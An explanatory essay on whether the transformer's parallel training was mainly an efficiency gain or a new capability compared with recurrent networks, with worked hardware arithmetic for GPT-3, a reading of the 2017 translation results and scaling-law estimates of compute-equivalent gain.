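# The transformer's parallel training: efficiency gain or new capability?

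## How recurrent networks and transformers are trained

A language model takes the start of a text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes its answers by drawing tokens from these probabilities. The standard design for large language models is the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Before that, the leading language models were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one token at a time and update a running summary of it at each step.

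Because the transformer, unlike a recurrent network, keeps no running summary, it can process all positions of a text at once in training. This suits the chips that laboratories use, graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which work best on large blocks of independent calculations. Since the transformer was introduced, training runs have become vastly larger and models far more capable. Researchers disagree about how much of this growth is due to parallel training, and about whether the transformer is mainly a more efficient way to do what recurrent networks already did or a source of new abilities.

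### Next-token training

Both kinds of network learn from the same exercise, which is to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of such predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that estimates each factor well can therefore estimate the probability of any text and also continue it. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answers. Predicting the next word takes more than grammar. Hanada (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* that predicting the word after "Messi is greater than" requires information about which footballers people compare with Messi and whether the preceding paragraph was about the 2022 World Cup final.

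The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens. Training repeats two passes over batches of text. The forward pass computes the predictions and the loss. The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

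During training, the model predicts each word from the actual preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. If it predicts "dog" where the text has "cat", it still uses "cat" to predict the next word. This practice is usually called teacher forcing. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes teacher forcing for recurrent networks, and it applies equally to transformers.

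### The recurrence and its waiting times

A recurrent network (RNN) keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length that has to stand for everything in the text so far. At each position t the network computes a new state from the old one and the current token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the token's vector by another, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh: hₜ = tanh(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ). A third matrix turns hₜ into probabilities for the next token. All three matrices are the same at every position, and the state before the first token is zero.

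The formula requires the network to compute its states in order. It needs h₁ to compute h₂ and h₂ to compute h₃, so it cannot compute h₁₀₀₀ until it has computed the previous 999 states. Hanada notes that a computer can prepare the token vectors together but must compute the states one by one.

The backward pass is also sequential. A change in hₜ affects the prediction at position t and, through hₜ₊₁, every later prediction. The algorithm must therefore compute how hₜ₊₁ affects the loss before it can do the same for hₜ. It starts at the end of the text and works back to the beginning, a procedure called backpropagation through time. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps forward and 1,000 back. More processors can speed up the arithmetic within a step, but they cannot reduce the number of steps.

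Engineers have some ways around this. They can process many texts side by side, so that the chip has more work to do in parallel at every step. But the backward pass needs the stored hidden states of every text in the batch, so memory runs short as texts get longer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) stressed this limit in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Engineers can also cut a long text into segments and train on each separately, which shortens the chain of steps but stops the network from learning links that cross a cut.

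The long chain causes a second difficulty, unrelated to speed. An early state's influence on a late one is the product of one factor for each step between them. If each factor is 0.9, less than three parts in 100,000 of the signal remain after 100 steps; if each is 1.1, the signal grows more than ten-thousandfold. The first case, called the vanishing gradient, makes it hard for the network to learn that an early token mattered. Hanada estimates that a simple recurrent network typically loses its memory within about ten steps.

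The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the main remedy, and it dominated language modelling before 2017. It adds a second state, the cell state cₜ, and changes it mostly by addition:

cₜ = rₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

Here zₜ is the candidate for new content, ⊙ means multiplication component by component, and rₜ and iₜ are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Where a component of rₜ is close to 1, the old content survives and the training signal passes back through it almost undiminished, while a value close to 0 discards the old content. A third gate controls how much of the cell state enters hₜ. A well-trained LSTM can hold information over several hundred steps, but its cell state has a finite number of components however long the text is.

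The LSTM computes its gates from hₜ₋₁, so it still cannot start position t until it has finished position t−1. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that a small change to the equations removes this constraint. If the gates and the new content depend only on the input tokens, the update becomes linear in the state, and an efficient algorithm can compute all the states in parallel. Linear recurrent networks such as Mamba make this change but lose the ability to perform some kinds of computation.

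### Self-attention

The transformer replaces recurrence with self-attention, in which each position draws directly on the contents of other positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At that point "it" could refer to the chicken or the road, so a useful representation of "it" should contain something of both. A recurrent network would need to have kept both nouns in its state, whereas self-attention can draw on them directly from their positions in the sentence.

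Each position starts with a vector for its token, to which the model adds information about the position, since attention by itself ignores word order. Three weight matrices turn this vector into three others. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key is what other positions compare their queries with, and the value is what they receive if the comparison succeeds. To update position i, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position it may draw on. A large product indicates a good match. A function named softmax converts the products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new content of position i is the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the operation fits in one line:

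Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector. Without the division by √dₖ, long vectors would produce large dot products, softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single position, and the gradients would become too small for learning. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. The original model had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only in the attention step.

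A model learning to predict the next token must not see that token in advance, so a causal mask sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation and masked only the decoder, the half that produces the output. Later language models generally use only that half.

### Four predictions at once

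If each word and the full stop in "Rain fell all night." is a token, the model makes four predictions.

| Position | Token | Comparisons that the mask allows | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | q₁·k₁ | fell |
| 2 | fell | q₂·k₁, q₂·k₂ | all |
| 3 | all | q₃·k₁, q₃·k₂, q₃·k₃ | night |
| 4 | night | q₄·k₁, q₄·k₂, q₄·k₃, q₄·k₄ | full stop |

One matrix multiplication computes all sixteen query-key products. The mask removes the six that pair a query with a later key, leaving the ten in the table. The softmax for the fourth row uses no result from the third, so the chip can compute all the rows together, and after the last layer the model has four probability distributions and four penalties. The rows can be computed together because the training text already contains "Rain", "fell" and "all". Position 4 takes the true word "all" as input, regardless of what the model would have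 predicted in its place.

Knowing the tokens in advance is not enough to make training parallel. Teacher forcing gives a recurrent network the true tokens too, but the network must still process them in order, because position 4 needs the hidden state h₃, which has to be computed first. In a transformer, each position receives information from other positions only through the layer below, which is already complete, so all positions in a layer can be computed at once. The layers themselves must still be computed in order. The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 sequential layers, whether the text has four tokens or two thousand.

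Recent attempts to put recurrence back into transformers make parallel training difficult again. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) adds a nonlinear recurrence to every layer. Training it exactly would mean processing each sequence in order, which is impractical, so training uses a two-pass approximation. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which training makes repeated passes over all positions in parallel and each pass takes its recurrent inputs from the one before.

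Irie and Gershman explain that the masked computation in an ordinary transformer gives the same outputs as a step-by-step procedure that adds one key and one value to a growing store at each token. Generating new text requires the step-by-step procedure because the later tokens do not exist yet.

### The 2017 comparison of layer types

Vaswani and colleagues justified their design by comparing four ways to connect the positions of a sequence. In their comparison, n is the number of positions, d is the length of the vector at each position, k is the number of neighbouring positions that a convolution combines, and r is the size of the neighbourhood in a restricted form of attention. O(…) gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

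| Layer type | Operations per layer | Sequential operations | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n²·d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n·d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k·n·d²) | O(1) | O(logₖ n) |
| Restricted self-attention | O(r·n·d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

Operations per layer means the total amount of arithmetic, regardless of how many processors share it. The count for self-attention includes n² because every position is compared with every other. The count for a recurrent layer includes d² because a vector is multiplied by a d × d matrix at each of the n positions. The ratio of attention's operations to the recurrent layer's is n/d. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of length 512, as in the original transformer, attention needs about a tenth as many operations. For a text of 8,192 tokens with the same vectors, it needs sixteen times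 as many. But vectors have grown along with texts. The largest Llama 3.1 model has vectors of length 16,384, and Jurafsky and Martin give 8,192 tokens as the training window for Llama 3, so n is half of d.

This column somewhat understates the transformer's arithmetic because it includes only attention. The feed-forward network that follows adds another term, so a full layer takes on the order of n²d + nd² operations. By this count, a transformer layer does not clearly require less arithmetic than a recurrent one.

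Sequential operations are those that must run one after another even with unlimited processors. A self-attention layer needs a constant number of them, while a recurrent layer needs one for each position in the sequence. This number limits how short training can be, however many processors are added.

The longest path is the number of steps a signal takes through the network between the two positions furthest apart. "Attention Is All You Need" includes this measure because shorter paths make it easier to learn that a distant word matters, as the vanishing gradient illustrates. A signal from the first token reaches the last through n updates in a recurrent layer, but in one step in self-attention. The paper acknowledges that self-attention causes some blurring, since each position receives an average over many others, and it introduces multiple heads partly to counteract this.

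### Three advantages that often run together

Transformers use the hardware more efficiently because their number of sequential operations doesn't grow with sequence length. When a chip has to finish computing h₃ before it can begin h₄, it spends much of its time below capacity. Processing positions in parallel gives it enough independent work to keep it busy. This shortens training and reduces the hours of chip time to pay for, even if the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

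Whether a transformer also learns more per operation is a separate question. If an LSTM and a transformer are trained with the same number of floating-point operations (FLOP), regardless of how long each takes, and the transformer ends with the lower loss, speed cannot be the reason. The 2017 comparison does not answer this question because it counts operations without measuring what a model learns from them. The short paths are at most a reason to expect a difference.

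A transformer can directly access text it has already processed. By the tenth page of a document, an LSTM has only what its fixed-size state has retained from the first page. A transformer still has a key and a value for every token on that page, provided the page is within its context window, the maximum length of text it can take in. The memory this requires grows with the length of the text, as does the computation needed to search it.

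Other designs have had only some of these advantages. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two convolutional networks that preceded the transformer, computed all positions in parallel, but the number of operations needed to connect two tokens grew with the distance between them. Most attention mechanisms before 2017 were used with a recurrent network, a combination that provided direct access without parallel training. The newer Recurrent Transformer also has direct access, since it attends to all its past hidden states, but *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) notes that it still has to be trained sequentially. Because the transformer has direct access and parallel training in the same layer, comparing it with an LSTM trained for the same number of GPU hours measures their combined effect. The 2017 translation results, in which the transformer scored better after less training, also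 measure this combined effect.

### Efficiency and capability

An efficiency innovation reaches the same result with fewer resources, while a capability innovation reaches a result the old method would not reach with any realistic amount. Resources here include arithmetic, chip-hours, money and calendar time, and a method may save one without saving another.

The distinction between an efficiency gain and a new capability depends largely on the word "realistic". If a new method shortens a training run from six months to three, a laboratory could have trained the same model with the old method by waiting longer, but no laboratory could have done so if the old method took a century. These savings differ only in size, yet the definitions count the first as an efficiency gain and the second as a new capability. A method can also provide a new capability without saving anything if the old design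 would fail at a task however long it was trained, for instance because its memory is too small to hold what the task requires.

Four overlapping positions on the transformer follow from these distinctions. The first is that parallel training was the decisive gain, because it made feasible training runs too large for recurrent networks to complete in an acceptable time. The second is that the transformer's larger advantage is in learning, since it reaches a lower loss than an LSTM for the same number of operations. The third is that attention gave models a new ability to use earlier text directly, which a fixed-size state cannot match. The fourth is that the transformer was one improvement among many and continued the existing trend of progress in language modelling.

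## The case that parallel training was the decisive gain

According to the first of the four positions, recurrent networks fell behind because laboratories could not train them at the scale that transformers soon reached. On this view, a recurrent network might have learned just as well from the same text, but training it would have taken too long for anyone to find out.

### What the inventors wanted to fix

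Vaswani and colleagues, who invented the transformer, gave this problem as their reason for abandoning recurrence. They acknowledged that others had reduced the computation in each recurrent step by splitting weight matrices into smaller factors and by activating only part of a network for each input. The steps still had to run in sequence, which the paper calls the fundamental constraint.

Jakob Uszkoreit, who first proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, made the same point for a wider audience in *Transformer*, an announcement on Google's research blog (Uszkoreit, 2017). He wrote that the transformer required less computation and fit the hardware better, and reported that training was up to ten times faster. Only the better fit to the hardware is a benefit of parallelism.

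His co-author Noam Shazeer, who had been working with LSTMs, recalled in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed* that his frustrations with them were mostly computational. When a chip multiplies a single vector by a weight matrix, it spends 99 percent of the time reading the matrix from memory. Processing many texts side by side makes better use of each read, but the memory this takes limits both the size of the model and the length of the texts. Shazeer made a more general point in 2025 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, saying that arithmetic now takes far fewer resources than moving data. He said deep learning took off because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which do a lot of arithmetic on relatively little data.

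Researchers who want to revive recurrent networks make the same case. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel, calls sequential computation "a fundamental barrier to scaling" and says the classic designs were sidelined because training them was inefficient.

These accounts are good evidence of why people switched but weaker evidence of why transformers turned out so well, since a design can succeed for reasons its inventors did not have in mind. The hardware argument, however, can be checked with arithmetic.

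### How often a chip can reuse a weight

A GPU keeps a model's weights in its main memory and does its arithmetic in separate units, which have only a small amount of fast on-chip storage. The GPU has to copy each weight into this storage before using it. It then does one multiplication and one addition with that weight for every row of input, where a row is the vector for one position in one text. The chip therefore does more arithmetic per copy when more rows are ready at the same time.

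The number of rows it takes to keep a chip busy follows from two figures on its data sheet. Nvidia rates the V100, the GPU on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, at 125 trillion half-precision operations per second, and its main memory delivers 900 billion bytes per second. A half-precision weight occupies two bytes, so 450 billion weights arrive every second. To match the arithmetic rate, each weight must take part in about 278 operations. At two operations per row, that makes 139 rows:

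rows needed = (125 × 10¹² / 450 × 10⁹) / 2 ≈ 139

With fewer rows than this, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory. With one row, they are active less than 1 percent of the time, which is consistent with Shazeer's figure.

During training, a transformer layer applies its weight matrices to every position of every text in the batch at once, so the input has one row for each token in the batch. In a recurrent network, the matrix U in hₜ = tanh(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ) can multiply only states that have already been computed. Each text has just one such state ready at a time, so the input to U has only one row for each text. At the next position, the chip has to use U again for the same small number of rows.

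Keeping U on the chip between steps would help, but the usual way of multiplying matrices on a GPU prevents this. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new type of recurrent layer, explains why. A GPU has many small processors, each with its own storage. It divides the output of a large multiplication among them, so each computes part of the new state hₜ. But each processor needs all of hₜ to compute its part of hₜ₊₁, so the processors must write their parts to main memory, wait until all have finished, and read back the result. Ordinary software also runs each step as a separate program, which has to reload its weights.

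### Why larger batches stop helping

The obvious remedy is to train on more texts at once, but memory is often the first obstacle. Mishra and colleagues note that large models rarely leave room for 16 or more sequences per GPU, even on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A second obstacle would remain with unlimited memory. Each update of the weights uses the gradient averaged over a batch, which is only an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the batch size. When batches are small, the error dominates, and doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates that training needs. When batches are large, the estimate already points in nearly the right direction, and further texts mostly confirm it. Researchers call the size at which this changeover happens the critical batch size.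 A common approximation gives the number of updates S and the number of tokens E needed to reach a certain loss:

S = S_min · (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min · (1 + B / B_crit)

Here B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, S_min is the number of updates needed with perfect gradients, and E_min is the number of tokens needed with very small batches. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to a fifth cuts the number of updates by 45 percent and increases the number of tokens by 9 percent. Raising it from the critical size to ten times that size also cuts the updates by 45 percent, but requires five and a half times as many tokens.

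The critical size varies with the task and tends to rise during training as the loss falls. It limits the number of tokens in a batch. A transformer turns all of those tokens into rows, but a recurrent network gets only one row per text, so it has fewer rows within the same limit when the texts are longer.

### GPT-3 as a worked example

OpenAI's published settings for GPT-3 show how large the difference can be. The biggest version, from 2020, has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, in batches of 3.2 million tokens split into texts of 2,048 tokens. Each batch therefore held about 1,560 texts, and the run took about 93,750 updates, ignoring the smaller batches at the start.

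A recurrent network of the same size, trained with the same batches and with all its weights taking part in the step-by-step recurrence, would not fit on a single V100, so each copy would need a group of chips. Several groups could share a batch by processing different texts and then combining their gradients, but each group would need about 140 rows to keep its chips busy.

| | Transformer | Recurrent network |
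|---|---|---|
| Rows in a batch for each weight | 3.2 million | about 1,560 |
| Groups of chips that one batch can keep busy | about 23,000 | about 11 |
| Forward steps per layer that must follow one another, whole run | about 94,000 | 192 million |

Nobody would use 23,000 groups, because each text would have to be split among about 15 of them. If each group takes at least one whole text, the transformer can still use 1,560 groups, each with 2,048 rows.

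The training time with 11 groups depends on the size of each group. With one chip for each layer, a group has 96 chips, and 11 groups have 1,056. In the interview with The Batch, Shazeer put the computation for training GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations. Real software does not reach a chip's peak rate, and *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) cites 30 percent of peak for Megatron, an optimised program for training transformers. At that rate, 1,056 V100s would need about 88 days. A transformer could run on 10,000 V100s and finish in about nine days.

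By this estimate, training a recurrent GPT-3 would have been possible but slow. It would have used no more chip-hours than the transformer, because its 1,056 chips would have been as fully used as the transformer's 10,000, but it would have taken more calendar time. Adding another 9,000 chips in more groups would not have shortened the training, because each group would have had fewer texts and its chips would have spent the time saved waiting for memory.

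The estimate understates the difficulty of fitting the work in memory. A group with 140 texts has to store states for about 287,000 positions until the backward pass. At GPT-3's width of 12,288 numbers, storing just one vector per position takes 7 gigabytes in every layer. The layer's weights, with the gradients and running averages that training usually keeps for them, take about 29 more. The total is about 36 gigabytes, and the larger version of the V100 has 32. The laboratory would have needed more chips per layer, or would have had to discard states and recompute them.

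Training time is also limited separately by each step having to wait for the previous one. The 192 million steps are the number of tokens in the run divided by the number of texts in a batch. If each step takes ten microseconds, roughly the time a GPU needs to start and finish a small calculation, the steps take 32 minutes in total when all layers work at once on successive positions. They take 51 hours when each of the 96 layers has to wait for the one below to finish the whole text. The backward pass roughly doubles both figures, so the delay is at most about four days.

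Limited weight reuse therefore slows training more than the sequence of steps itself. One layer of GPT-3 has about 1.8 billion weights, or 3.6 gigabytes, and a V100 needs four milliseconds to read them, 400 times the assumed length of a step. Reading them 192 million times takes nine days for the forward pass alone, compared with half an hour for the same steps without the reads.

A recurrent network needs more steps as the training data grows, unless batches grow too, because the number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the texts per batch. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3. With the batches and chips of the example, a recurrent network would need twelve years for that much text. The H100's memory is not quite four times as fast as the V100's, so the run would still take more than three years on H100s. This makes the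 argument for parallel training much stronger than it is for GPT-3, because a delay from nine days to three months is an inconvenience, but few laboratories would start a run that lasts for years.

### What better recurrent software can recover

In practice, only some of the weights have to be applied one position at a time, although the example assumes that all of them do. The product W xₜ depends on the layer's input and not on its previous state, so a chip can compute it for all positions together once the layer below has finished. Nvidia's cuDNN, a library of routines for neural networks, does this for LSTMs. Feed-forward networks like the transformer's can also process all positions together, and in an LSTM whose layers include them, only about a quarter of the weights multiply the previous state.

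This loosens the limit considerably. If the laboratory spread the batch over 110 groups instead of 11, each group would have 14 texts, and the recurrent quarter of the work would take ten times as long as it would with enough rows. The other three quarters would run at full speed, so the chips would achieve about 31 percent of that speed overall, instead of 10 percent.

Layers can also work in a pipeline, as the estimate of 88 days already assumes. While the second layer processes position 5, the first can process position 6. Pipelining conflicts somewhat with computing W xₜ for all positions together, because the lower layer must first finish many of them. Engineers can compromise by passing positions upwards in blocks. Mishra and colleagues describe a related scheme for long texts, in which each GPU takes one section of the text and needs only a single state from the GPU before it. The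 GPUs stay busy if they have other texts to process while they wait for that state.

Another possibility is to use a larger group of chips. If eight chips share each layer, each reads an eighth of the weights, and every step is up to eight times as fast. But the chips must exchange parts of the state at every position. Transformers also divide layers among chips, but those chips exchange results for thousands of positions at a time, so the fixed delay of each exchange matters much less.

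The most direct solution is to load the recurrent weights onto the chip once and keep them there while the network processes a whole text, as Persistent RNNs did in 2016. Each read from memory then serves every position, as in a transformer. But the chip can store very little. At GPT-3's width, one recurrent matrix takes 302 megabytes and an LSTM has four of them, while the registers of a V100 hold about 20 megabytes in total.

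FlashRNN, a set of GPU routines from 2025, gets around this by dividing the hidden state into blocks that do not interact within the recurrence. Dividing a state of 12,288 numbers into 96 blocks of 128 shrinks a recurrent matrix from 302 megabytes to 3. Each of the GPU's small processors can then hold the weights and state of a block, so the state no longer has to pass through main memory between steps. This changes the network, since information can pass from one block to another only outside the recurrence. FlashRNN also still needs many texts at once to run efficiently, because the GPU's fast matrix units work on at least 16 rows at a time and FlashRNN fills missing rows with zeros. Mishra and colleagues calculate that with four texts per GPU, 75 percent of the recurrent arithmetic is wasted.

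Their measurements show how much the software matters. They trained models with 7 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for each token, and varied the type of layer and the routines. With texts of 4,096 tokens, a FlashRNN routine that merges all steps into one GPU program had 2.4 times the throughput of one that runs them separately. Their own routine for the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, had 3.9 times the throughput of the unmerged one. In another test, whose set-up may differ, a transformer was about nine times as fast as the unmerged routine but only 2.2 times as fast as the GRU. With texts of 16,384 tokens, it was 26 times as fast as the unmerged routine and 2.7 times as fast as the GRU. The merged FlashRNN routines had run out of memory by that length.

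With good software, a recurrent network is thus perhaps two or three times slower than a transformer at this size. That gap is much smaller than the worked example suggests, although it may not hold for runs on thousands of chips, where each chip has fewer texts. Reaching that speed also took years of work. In 2017 the transformer needed only ordinary matrix multiplication, for which every GPU already had fast routines.

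Transformers also leave much of their chips' capacity unused. Ivanov and colleagues tested BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018, on V100s, using eight texts of 512 tokens. That gave 4,096 rows, far more than the 140 that weight reuse requires. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic in a BERT layer but only 61 percent of the running time. The rest of the time went on operations such as softmax and normalisation, which do little arithmetic on each number they read. By merging such operations and rearranging the data in memory, the researchers made the layer 1.3 times as fast. Many rows are therefore necessary but not sufficient for high utilisation, and the fair comparison for a recurrent network is the utilisation that transformers achieve in practice.

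### The 2017 translation results

The first evidence that parallel training helped came from machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours and the big model three and a half days. They used 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French.

"Attention Is All You Need" measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. Its results table also includes an estimate of the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train each model. The table below gives the main entries. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

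| Model | Type | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Cost, German | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | recurrent | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | convolutional | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | recurrent | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT + RL ensemble | recurrent | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | convolutional | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
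| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | attention | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In English-to-German translation, even the base transformer beat every earlier model, including the ensembles. In English-to-French translation, the big transformer had the best score, although the paper's text gives its score as 41.0 and the abstract and table give it as 41.8.

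The cost columns look like a count of operations, but nobody counted any. The paper multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed rate for each type of GPU, which for the P100 was 9.5 trillion operations per second. Three and a half days on eight such chips come to exactly the figure in the table:

302,400 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹

The calculation treats a chip that is waiting for memory as if it were working at the assumed rate. A low estimate can therefore mean that a model learned more from each operation, or that it kept its chips busier. On German, the base transformer appears to have used a seventh as many operations as GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system. If GNMT's chips achieved a seventh of the transformer's utilisation, both models did the same amount of arithmetic. These columns measure chip time, so they cannot be used to distinguish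 the first position from the second, that transformers learn more per operation.

The size of the saving also depends heavily on which entries one compares. The ratios in the table range from no saving to more than 300-fold, but the models at both extremes differ in quality. On German, the big transformer used the same amount of training compute as the single GNMT model and scored almost four points higher. On French, the GNMT ensemble used 333 times as much compute as the base transformer, which scored three points lower.

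The comparison makes more sense when limited to cases in which the transformer scored higher. The single models in the table took three to seven times as much training compute as the base model on German, and five to seven times as much as the big model on French. These figures fit Uszkoreit's "up to an order of magnitude". The ensembles took 23 to 55 times as much. But an ensemble takes about eight times as much compute as one of its members and gains at most 1.7 points here, so using less compute than an ensemble is easy.

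Translation is also a mild test of the hardware argument, because sentences are short. The transformer's batches held about 25,000 source-language tokens. If sentences average 25 tokens, that is 1,000 sentences, or 125 for each of the eight GPUs. A P100 working in single precision needs only about 26 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a recurrent network with the same batches would have had enough, at one row per sentence. It would still have lost time running its steps in order and moving data between them. The shortage of rows is severe in the GPT-3 example because the texts are 2,048 tokens long.

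ConvS2S also computed all positions of a training text at once, so it offers a partial check on how much parallelism achieved by itself. It scored about half a point higher than GNMT on both German and French, with less than half the estimated training compute on German and slightly more on French. The base transformer scored two points higher than ConvS2S on German with a third of the compute, and the big transformer scored more than a point higher on French with less than a sixth. If parallel training were the whole explanation, the transformer should have done only about as well as ConvS2S. Some of the difference may come from better training settings, errors in the chip speeds assumed in the compute estimates, or attention using a GPU more efficiently than convolution does. The rest would have to come from how much the transformer learned from each operation.

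## The case that transformers learn more from each operation

The transformer outperforms ConvS2S even though both train in parallel. This fits the second of the four positions, that a transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM for the same number of operations. On this view, the gap between transformers and LSTMs also widens as the number of operations grows, so it looks smaller in small experiments than it is in a modern training run.

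Training takes the same number of operations whether a thousand chips finish the work in a day or one chip takes almost three years. Because the count doesn't reflect parallelism, any saving in operations comes on top of the transformer's higher throughput. If an LSTM needs ten times as many operations as a transformer to reach a certain loss, and its chips complete them half as fast, it needs twenty times as many chip-hours.

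### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's result. A gain of 5 means the new method needs a fifth of the operations. One number is enough only if the saving is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C).

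The shape of this function follows from scaling laws, formulas that describe how loss falls as training runs grow. Loss has a floor above zero, because most texts could continue in more than one way and no model can predict them perfectly. The part of the loss above the floor tends to fall as a power of compute. With E for the floor, the two designs then have these curves:

LSTM: L − E = b · C^(−β)

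Transformer: L − E = a · C^(−α)

The exponents α and β determine how steeply loss falls, and the coefficients a and b determine how high each curve starts. A transformer with compute C/f matches an LSTM with compute C when

a · (C/f)^(−α) = b · C^(−β)

The left side equals a · C^(−α) · f^α. Dividing both sides by a · C^(−α) leaves f^α = (b/a) · C^(α−β), and taking the root gives

f(C) = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

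If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If α is larger than β, the gain is scale-dependent and grows with compute. A small difference between the exponents is enough to make the gain grow substantially, because C ranges over many powers of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted both curves to their own experiments. With a floor of 1.9, they found b = 39.7 and β = 0.067 for the LSTM, and a = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for a modern transformer. These values give

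f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. For an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ operations, the loss above the floor is 39.7 × (10¹⁸)^(−0.067), or 2.47. The transformer's curve reaches the same value at 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, 26 times fewer. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets.

| LSTM's compute | Loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain f(C) |
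|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.8 | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.4 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.2 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 339 |

Only the first two rows lie within the range of the LSTM experiments. The others assume that both curves continue unchanged.

Because the transformer's advantage depends on scale, its measured size also depends on which model's operation count is held fixed. A transformer can match an LSTM given 10¹⁸ operations while using 26 times fewer. But a transformer given 10¹⁸ operations reaches a loss of 3.7, which an LSTM needs 91 times as many operations to match. Both figures come from the same pair of curves, and the second is larger because it compares the designs at a lower loss, where they are further apart.

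### Early scaling laws

Recurrent networks had scaling laws before transformers did. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained LSTM language models on between 0.1 and 40 percent of a billion-word text collection (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). Loss fell smoothly as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about −0.066. Doubling the data lowered the loss by 4.4 percent, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data.

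Hestness and colleagues also tried recurrent highway networks, which update their state quite differently, and found almost exactly the same exponent. Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 percent worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate. They concluded from these and similar results in translation, image recognition and speech recognition that a better architecture shifts the curve down without making it steeper. If the same were true of the transformer, α would equal β and its gain would be constant.

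That conclusion does not extend very well to the transformer. Hestness and colleagues tested no pure transformer; their networks with attention also had LSTM layers. They also measured how loss depends on data, whereas the gain in the formula depends on compute. Still, Gundlach and colleagues cite one later result in the same direction. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in the data exponent between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

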